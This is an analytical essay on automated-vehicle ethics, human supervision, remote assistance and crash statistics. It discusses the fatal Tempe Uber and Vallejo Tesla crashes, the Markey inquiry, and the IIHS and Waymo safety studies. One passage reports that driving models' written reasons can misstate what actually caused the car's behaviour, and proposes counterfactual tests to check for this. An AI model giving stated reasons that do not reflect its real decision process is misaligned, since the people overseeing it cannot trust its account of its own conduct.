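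The first premise has the same weakness as the old argument about tacit knowledge, because a machine can learn from examples that nobody has turned into principles. Researchers are now collecting such examples of moral decisions. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025), the philosopher Veljko Dubljević and his team announced that they had validated a way to study moral decisions in driving and wanted to use the data to train automated vehicles. They tested it on philosophers, whom they considered the most critical audience available. Dubljević points out that very few people try to hurt anyone on the road, so his work deals with more familiar behaviour than the Moral Machine did.

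Training on such judgments would avoid the need for a complete code, but it would not show that the machine had learned what the examples have in common. A network might learn that people disapprove of speeding past schools and still fail to apply this to playgrounds. Philosophers' approval of the test does not bear on this, because it concerns how the team measures human judgment, not how a machine uses the results.

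The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots used in war would also need to interpret and respond to human blame, because they are certain to make mistakes. For automated cars, only the makers do this at present, as Waymo did after the school-bus citations.

A car may also not need moral judgment. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine which is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgments. That is plausible for a machine that might have to advise on anything from a divorce to a war. An ADS faces a narrower set of moral questions, mostly about danger, delay and priority. People can settle many of these beforehand, but not all, because McDowell's awkward cases will arise in traffic too. But if the car can stop safely and wait for help, a gap in its moral code need not cause a serious wrong.

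### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection from Purves and colleagues would apply even to a machine that always did what a good person would do:

1. Anyone who makes a decision about life and death should make it for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
3. Therefore something is morally wrong with letting machines make such decisions, even when they decide correctly.

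To support the first premise, they imagine a soldier who is a sociopath. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, but he does so because he likes following orders, and other people's suffering means nothing to him. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even though he does nothing a good soldier would not do. The second premise relies on the view that acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires. A planner that leaves room for a cyclist assigns a number to her risk, but on this view it does not care about her or understand why the number matters.

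Purves and colleagues hope that the objection does not rule out driverless cars, which they expect to do a lot of good. They distinguish genuine moral mistakes from empirical mistakes (failing to detect a pedestrian) and practical ones (braking too late). In their view, driverless cars would be valuable because they make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. They also regard the objection as one of several considerations, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

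Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that the objection applies to cars too, since they also sometimes make decisions about life and death. He argues that people who accept automated cars have no good reason to reject automated weapons on this basis. But somebody who shares the unease about the sociopathic soldier could use the same comparison to object to both.

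The soldier kills people on purpose, so it is reasonable to care about the motives for doing so, whereas a car passing a cyclist is meant to get by without hurting her. A later argument from some of the same philosophers applies even less to driving. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins base their objection to such weapons on what combatants owe one another, and a pedestrian has no comparable relationship with the cars around her.

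Human drivers don't always act for good reasons either. One driver slows down outside a school because she is afraid of hurting a child, and another because he is afraid of a fine. We may think better of her, but the children are equally safe with both, and no one proposes to take away his licence. If a machine that had no reasons killed four people over a distance in which conscientious humans killed ten, insisting on good motives would mean six more deaths. Purves and colleagues allow for this, so their objection can't by itself justify keeping a safer machine off the road.

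Motives do matter indirectly, because they help predict what a driver will do next. A driver who slows down out of concern for children will also do so outside an unmarked playground, but one who fears a fine may speed up where there is no camera. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, note a common and plausible worry that robots will lack capacities people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. The worry matters in practice if empathy helps people behave well in situations that nobody prepared them for. A driver who had braked out of concern for the woman in the Cruise crash would have checked on her before driving on.

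The reasons that some newer driving models write down are a poor substitute, because they had little effect on the car's path in the KAIST tests. A model could write that it was slowing down to protect a child when something else caused it to slow down, such as a parked van that often appeared in similar recordings. Engineers can check for this by removing the van from the scene, leaving the child, and seeing whether the car still slows down. They don't have to decide whether a machine can care about anyone.

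## Human supervisors and remote assistants

Automated cars still depend on people to correct or advise them. The person may be in the driver's seat or in an office on another continent, and may steer the car or only answer a question about it.

| Role | Where the person is | Who steers and brakes | When the person has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | driver's seat of an ordinary car | the system, while the driver supervises | at any moment, often without warning |
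| Safety driver | inside a test vehicle | the ADS | at any moment, often without warning |
| Remote assistant | an office | the ADS | when a car asks for help |
| Remote driver | an office | the person | for as long as she is driving |

A safety driver does much the same work as a Level 2 driver but is an employee, so a company can train her, limit her hours and check on her. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman notes that some remote operators have steering wheels and either drive the vehicle or watch it continuously in case they have to take over.

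### Why it is hard to watch a system that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. Bainbridge added that operators lose skills they no longer practise, and that they need time to understand a situation before they can take charge of it. Some plant operators came in a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver may have two seconds to take over.

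Better software can make a car harder to supervise. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour spends about 333 hours at the wheel. If her Level 2 system requires her to intervene in an emergency once a year, with three seconds to act, she has to stay alert for all 333 hours to catch it. If engineers make the software ten times more reliable, the emergency comes once in ten years. The car becomes safer only if her chance of missing the emergency rises less than tenfold.

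Studies suggest that drivers' attention does slip. IIHS reported in 2024 that volunteers who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month learned the pattern of its attention reminders and fitted other activities around them. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews by Sina Nordhoff and colleagues with 103 users of Tesla's systems. Some found the hands-on-wheel check easy to get around, and others used the software in unsafe places because they did not understand its limits. Interviews can't show how common these problems are.

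In a study of 26 professional safety drivers, also described by Mukherjee and colleagues, the drivers learned where the software tended to fail and braked, steered or took over early. Intervening early makes the trip safer, but it can hide the software's faults from the engineers who need to find them.

Google ran into the attention problem more than a decade ago, when it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways under supervision. Cameras caught some employees napping or putting on make-up. The company gave up on supervised driving as a product and instead worked on cars that would not need a driver.

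### The Tempe death of March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system approached at about 44 miles an hour, with one safety driver aboard. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras.

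| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | not yet detected | | safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | vehicle | not into the car's path | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | staying still | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | staying still | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternating | along the next lane or staying still | none |
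| 2.6 | bicycle | staying still | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | staying still, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | one-second pause before any braking |
| about 1 | bicycle | in the car's lane | safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alarm sounds, with a plan to slow gradually |
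| 0.02 | bicycle | in the car's lane | safety driver turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software based its forecasts on an object's past positions and discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her movement across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

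When the software finally recognised the emergency, a second design decision delayed its response. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they programmed a one-second pause for the software to check the hazard or the safety driver to take over. The car did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

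The errors before the pause mattered more than the pause itself. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from the start of the pause would have cut the impact speed from 39 to roughly 18 miles an hour, but the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have been doing about 35. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and could have stopped in about 140 feet, even with the gradual build-up.

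The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

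### The safety driver in Tempe

Uber's safety driver had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and records showed it was streaming a television programme. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, nearly 11 minutes in all. About 23 minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. By then she had completed the 11-mile test route 73 times with the software driving.

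She could respond quickly to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. But it gave her no warning of Herzberg until a fifth of a second before impact, so she could have prevented the crash only by already watching the road. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. They visited the site at the same hour and found that visibility was considerably better than in the dashboard video, which makes avoiding her look almost impossible because she emerges from the dark about two seconds before the car hits her.

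The agency named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing causes to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had recordings of its safety drivers but rarely checked them. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while Cruise was using two (Fortune, 2019). The safety driver broke Uber's rules, which required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel. But Uber had left the hardest emergencies to one person doing a task that Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier as nearly impossible.

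Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is believable, because the revised version kept an object's history when its classification changed. But engineers who know how a crash happened can usually write software that would have prevented it, so Uber's claim is weak evidence of how the new software would have handled other unexpected pedestrians.

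### The Vallejo death of October 2026

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. He was reportedly crossing the freeway on foot from the right shoulder. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the driver, a 26-year-old from San Francisco, said the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, despite its name.

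The California Highway Patrol reviewed the dashboard video and said the car had been travelling at 70 miles an hour and had braked and steered left before its right front corner hit the man. At least one more vehicle then struck him. Officers did not cite the Tesla driver at the scene and were still investigating.

The driver's statement was the only public evidence that the software had been on. The published account also didn't establish whether he or the software had braked and steered, when the braking began, or where he had been looking. The speed is ambiguous too. If the car was going 70 at impact, the brakes can barely have taken effect, but if it was going 70 before braking, it may have slowed considerably.

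These details determine what the crash is evidence of. If the software braked late, it failed to detect or anticipate the man in time. If the driver braked because the software had not, he was supervising but reacted too late. Perhaps nobody could have saved the man. At 70 miles an hour a car needs about 70 metres to stop at the braking rate used in the Tempe calculation, plus another 31 metres for each second before the brakes come on. Tesla's data logs could probably show which of these happened, as Uber's did in Tempe.

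### How a car asks for remote assistance

A remote assistant does not have to watch a car that seldom needs help, because the car contacts her when it does. The most detailed public accounts of this arrangement come from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. His office published their replies together. The first is *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter on behalf of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks.

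Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped behind the double-parked van and its software can't tell whether the van is parked or queueing. A typical request, put together from the letters of Waymo and Motional, would go like this:

1. The ADS sends a request. Waymo's cars may do this even when the software could confidently proceed on its own.
2. A dispatch program passes the request to a free assistant with the right training. She has not been following this car and may have just helped one in another city.
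3. She sees images from the car's cameras, with a question to answer or a plan to approve.
4. The ADS keeps working on the problem. If the traffic beyond the van drives off and the van stays put, the software may settle the question itself. Waymo wrote that this happens with the "vast majority" of requests.
5. If the question is still open, the assistant tells the car that the van is parked, approves its plan, or suggests another path.
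6. The ADS checks the suggestion against its surroundings at that moment. It may go ahead, wait for a cyclist to pass first, or reject the suggestion.
7. The assistant returns to the pool. If nothing has worked, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to collect it.

Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The check in step 6 makes this credible for some kinds of advice. If an assistant suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. But a car requests help interpreting something when its software can't interpret it confidently, so the software has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. This is presumably why a Waymo car in Austin accepted an assistant's mistaken "No" about a school bus.

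Remote assistance also replaces one of Bainbridge's problems with another. The assistant doesn't have to stay alert for a year to catch one error, but she hasn't seen the previous minute of driving and has seconds to understand the scene. A human driver who stopped behind the van would have seen it pull up.

### What the companies told Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports the findings of an inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. His office worked alone, although the inquiry is often called a Senate investigation, and a single senator cannot force companies to answer. The delays below are one-way signal times between the car and the remote assistant.

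| Company | Where its assistants work | Delay reported |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | none given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | none given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the United States, 250 abroad |
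| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a serious safety problem, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car is stopped and waiting for advice about a van, since the assistant takes several seconds to look and reply. Because of that response time, remote assistance also can't prevent a sudden collision, and Waymo wrote that it isn't meant to.

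Delay matters more if a remote worker is steering. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stopped or moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and then drive it at up to 10. Tesla gave no figure for the delay. Waymo has a tool that would let a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but it said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

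About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where the company requires them to have a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey objects that they may not know American traffic rules, which is a reasonable concern when they are asked about a rule. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so hiring only in the United States would not have prevented that mistake. Waymo reserves the most complex work, such as dealing with a collision or the police, for a team based entirely in the United States.

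Working hours also vary among the companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. None of the companies published error rates that would show whether longer shifts lead to worse advice.

The companies withheld much of what Markey had asked for:

- All seven refused to disclose how often their cars use remote assistance.
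- Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Waymo gave no figure for how often an assistant's input changes what the car does.
- May Mobility and Tesla kept their internal rules confidential, including how many cars each assistant may serve.
- Tesla did not answer a question about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part, and May Mobility called the details confidential. Motional said it had had none.

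Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by early 2026. It did not disclose the total number of interactions, so the cars may now need less help overall, or they may need it more often for other reasons.

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate further and said he was working on legislation, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

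### What Waymo's staffing can show

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Together the cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, roughly 1,600 of them were driving at a typical moment, too many for 70 people to have been secretly steering them all.

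The same figures are much less informative about how often the cars request help. If each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time, 70 assistants can handle 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. If they are busy for only a tenth of their shift, the rate falls to one every 28 miles. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen over time, but without the rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether a ten-mile ride usually involves several requests or none.

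### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected up to 130,000 customers at once, and social media videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). School Bus Fleet later wrote that hundreds of Waymo's cars had stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles.

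Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, the usual rule in California, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from an assistant before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

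Average demand does not seem high enough to explain the backlog. If the 7,000 crossings were spread over six hours, there were about 20 a minute. Even if each had produced a request that took a minute to answer, 20 assistants could have kept up. But if half the crossings fell within a single half-hour, there were about 117 a minute, more than the 70 assistants on duty two months later could have handled. The shortage may also have been only of assistants trained for that kind of request, since no others could answer it. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the staff available or the length of the delays.

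A small pool of remote assistants works on an ordinary day because cars need help at different times. In a power cut, they need help at the same time, and every car that waits at a junction makes the traffic around it worse. Human drivers at a traffic light that has lost power may be slow or rude, but each decides when to go without waiting for an assistant.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, when it wanted to be especially cautious. Removing them makes a backlog less likely, but also removes a person who might have noticed that a particular junction was unsafe to cross in the usual way.

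In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that after a blackout had gone wrong, regulators should demand some proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as knock out traffic signals, so the cars might need far more help just as they lost contact with their remote assistants. The companies say their cars would stop safely if they lost contact, but large numbers of cars stopped in the road could still delay ambulances.

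### Whether human judgment has only moved elsewhere

Critics can argue that driverless cars have moved human judgment to an office without replacing it. The cars ask for help with unusual closures and strange obstacles, the cases people have long said machines could not handle. Koopman sees the claim that assistants only give hints and play no part in safety as a way for the industry to avoid accountability. Miller (2026) argues in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* that people should treat the partnership between humans and automated vehicles as normal. The companies say that the ADS does all the driving and that an assistant is more like a dispatcher who tells a lorry driver about a closed road.

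How often the cars ask for help, the figure Markey most wanted, would not settle this dispute, because the rate can be the same whether humans or the machine exercise most of the judgment. Suppose a car makes one request every 50 miles. If it meets a situation that calls for driving judgment only once in 50 miles, and asks every time, humans exercise all the judgment, even though they spend less than 1 per cent of the trip doing it. If such situations come up every mile and the car asks about one in 50 of them, the machine exercises nearly all of it.

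The second case seems more accurate for some kinds of judgment. Many times an hour, a car has to anticipate a pedestrian, negotiate a narrow gap or decide how much room to leave a cyclist, usually faster than an assistant could reply, so those decisions stay with the ADS and the engineers who designed it. The critics have a stronger argument about unfamiliar scenes and doubts over which rule applies, where a car can stop and wait for a person's answer.

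Companies could directly measure how much remote assistants contribute by recording what the ADS would have done just before each answer arrived and comparing it with what the car did afterwards. If the two nearly always matched, the assistants would mostly be confirming decisions the machine had already made. Engineers could also replay requests in simulation with the answer missing or deliberately wrong. The car would depend on people for safety if a wrong answer made it break rules or hit things, but only for convenience if a missing answer just made it wait longer.

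To make sense of these results, outsiders would also need to know how often the cars faced similar situations without requesting help. Much of the data already exists. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day, and May Mobility told him that it logs every suggestion its assistants make.

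## Crash records of driverless cars and human drivers

Crash records can show whether people get hurt less often around driverless cars than around cars that humans drive. They can't be used to measure how much of the judgment is the software's, because they also depend on the car's remote assistants and the company's choice of roads. Only Waymo has published enough data to compare injury rates with any confidence.

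### What a fair comparison needs

A fleet that doubles its driving will have about twice as many crashes even if it drives as well as before, so a comparison needs mileage as well as crash counts. Both records also need to count the same thing, either crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, according to figures that Waymo cites. An operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its record with the 1.9 figure makes it look almost twice as bad as it is.

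The comparison should also cover the same kinds of roads. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a average human crash rate that includes freeways is too strict a benchmark for a driverless taxi that never uses them. Crowded districts also have more crashes than quiet ones in the same city.

Differences in reporting thresholds have caused the most trouble in comparing the crash records of driverless cars and human drivers. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact. One company reported a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report far less, and over half of American crashes never reach the police, including about a third of those that injure someone.

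The last requirement is a rule on fault. On 26 July 2026 a sedan and a Waymo car collided near downtown Los Angeles, and at least two people went to hospital. Waymo said the sedan was travelling at about 50 miles an hour when it hit a pedestrian and then swerved into the Waymo car, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple people injured in collision involving Waymo near downtown Los Angeles* (2026). Most studies would count this crash against Waymo even if that account is right, which is fair as long as they also count crashes in which human drivers were not at fault.

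### The IIHS study of July 2026

For the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents away from public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, which left 736.

They then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. For human drivers, they used police records from the same urban areas. They excluded freeway crashes and mileage from the human data because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time.

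Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 per million miles over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent. In the table, the expected number is the number of crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's distance in that city.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference in rate |
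|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 2 | +3% |

The Austin result means very little because it rests on only two Waymo crashes. Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. The San Francisco result is more precise but still uncertain, since 25 crashes are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 4 to 58 per cent. The human figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the region's, the 35 per cent reduction understates Waymo's advantage.

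The result depends heavily on a subjective judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report. Waymo's crash rate would have been 83 per cent above the human one if Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 of its driverless crashes, and 88 per cent below if they had counted only the 25 they were sure about. They chose a middle course that leans against Waymo, counting every "maybe" as a "yes". As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal reports and found them in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the rest. Their judgments were therefore related to what people actually did, but far from perfectly.

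Waymo's cars clearly run into the back of other vehicles less often than human drivers do, but it is uncertain whether other drivers hit them from behind less often. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have hit another vehicle from behind about 22 times in two-vehicle crashes, and other drivers would have hit them from behind about 22 times. Waymo's cars actually hit another vehicle twice, a rate 91 per cent lower than the human one. Other drivers hit them 13 times, a rate 40 per cent lower, but the interval runs from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. These results do not suggest that cautious braking makes other drivers hit Waymo's cars more often.

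Driverless cars in the study had injury crashes 81 per cent less often than human drivers. The study provided little evidence about the risk to people outside cars, because only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists. The rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19 per cent above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval ran from 62 per cent below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate.

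### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo's own analysis covers more than five times the distance, 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The company publishes each result as a percentage reduction and as a number of crashes avoided. Together these give the underlying counts:

expected crashes = crashes avoided ÷ percentage reduction

observed crashes = expected crashes − crashes avoided

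For pedestrian injuries, dividing 87 by 0.93 gives about 94 expected crashes, and subtracting 87 leaves about 7. The same calculation gives the other counts, to within one because of rounding.

| Crashes causing | Avoided | Reduction | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% | 58 | 3 |
| An airbag to open in any vehicle | 357 | 82% | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 841 | 82% | 1,024 | 183 |
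| Injury to a pedestrian | 87 | 93% | 94 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 56 | 86% | 65 | 9 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 36 | 82% | 44 | 8 |

These numbers are large enough to fill the gap IIHS left. Allowing for chance, the reduction is probably between 85 and 97 per cent for pedestrian crashes, of which Waymo had seven, and between 74 and 94 per cent for cyclist crashes. Both ranges assume that Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is right.

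Waymo makes two adjustments to reach that estimate. It first raises the count of injury crashes involving human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police. Without this step, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would still be 74 per cent, rather than 82. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

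The second adjustment helps explain why the IIHS study and Waymo's own figures disagree about San Francisco. It was the large city where Waymo did worst in the IIHS study, but Waymo's figures show the biggest reduction in injury crashes there, 90 per cent. Most of the gap comes from the human crash rates used for comparison. IIHS found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles among the region's human drivers, while Waymo uses 6.71 for the area it serves. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest presumably comes from Waymo's narrower area and its weighting towards busy streets. Waymo's method better matches the streets its cars drive on but relies on more modelling. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 47 per cent lower than the IIHS human rate, even though it includes injuries too slight for IIHS to count.

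The reductions differ greatly by type of crash. Waymo expected 404 injury crashes between vehicles whose paths met at junctions, and its cars had 15. It expected 169 rear-end injury crashes and its cars had 88, which is nearly half of their remaining injury crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes and found a similar pattern, with another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

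The percentage reductions have hardly changed as the fleet has grown. In June, Waymo (2026) published results for about 220 million miles driven up to the end of March, and the reductions were within two percentage points of the later ones. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's announcement that the consistency of the results across cities supported the conclusions.

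### Earlier studies and insurance claims

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published two peer-reviewed studies before these figures. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. The second, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The biggest reduction was at junctions, and single-vehicle crashes that caused injury also fell by more than chance would explain. Waymo's current figures use the same methods, so they extend this work but don't independently confirm it.

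Insurance claims are a more independent check. Liability claims do not depend on police reports, and they take some account of fault because people make them when they hold somebody else responsible for their losses. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 88 per cent fewer liability claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury.

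Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older ones. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer vehicles explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. But claims can take years to settle, and liability claims miss crashes in which nobody seeks compensation.

### Jang's comparison of crash types

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint from November, compares 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. It compares the types of crashes rather than how often they happen, so it doesn't need mileage data and can include every company that files federal reports.

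Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The first type was a vehicle turning across another's path, as in the left turn that Levy and Murnane thought no machine could manage. Its share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human drivers' share, depending on which crashes Jang judged serious enough to count. The second type was single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, whose share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human drivers' share.

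A small share of crashes does not prove that a car is good at avoiding that kind of crash. If other drivers rear-ended driverless cars twice as often, left turns would make up a smaller share even if nobody had become better at turning. Jang's result also combines crashes in which the driverless car was turning with those in which it was going straight and somebody turned in front of it. Waymo's figures help with the first problem because they show crashes at junctions falling per mile as well.

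For rear-end crashes, Jang compared how often driverless cars hit another vehicle with how often another vehicle hit them. Among human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1 because every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. For driverless cars it was 0.121, or about one crash as the striking vehicle for every eight as the struck vehicle. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. This is some of the little evidence that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead. The method assumes that how often others hit a car depends only on how much it drives. A car that brakes abruptly would be hit more often, so its ratio would make it seem safer than it is.

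Jang used a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the crash reports into types. Its classifications were correct for 74 per cent of the reports that had fields to check them against. The errors do little to weaken the result for single-vehicle crashes, because the model identified every such crash and wrongly included some others, which overstates their share.

The turning result is less certain because the data have no field for the direction each vehicle was heading. Jang tested it by counting every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn, which must include too many crashes. The driverless share was usually lower than the human share, but exceeded it when Jang adjusted the human sample to resemble the roads where driverless cars operate.

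Jang also found that the companies' descriptions of the crashes biased the model's answers. The fields that record where the vehicles touched show that the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model, which was given only the descriptions, identified seven of these, even though Jang had told it to ignore fault and consider only the contact. Jang therefore used the fields instead of the model's answers to calculate the rear-end ratio.

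### Why deaths are hard to count

People often ask whether driverless cars kill fewer people, and deaths are the outcome on which the evidence is thinnest. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explained the difficulty in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a fleet causes deaths at an average rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without any is

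P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet with no deaths is at least this safe, the chance of such a clean record at the human rate must be no more than 5 per cent. This requires rn to be about 3.0, so

n = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

Waymo had driven almost this distance by June, but the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths. With two deaths, the same test would take about 578 million miles. The figure of 1.09 is also the wrong benchmark for Waymo, because it counts people killed on all roads, including freeways. A fair comparison would count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets.

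In the four urban areas covered by the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The study found no fatal crashes for Waymo by the end of 2024, but that was weak evidence of a lower rate. At the human rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have about a one in three chance of avoiding a fatal crash.

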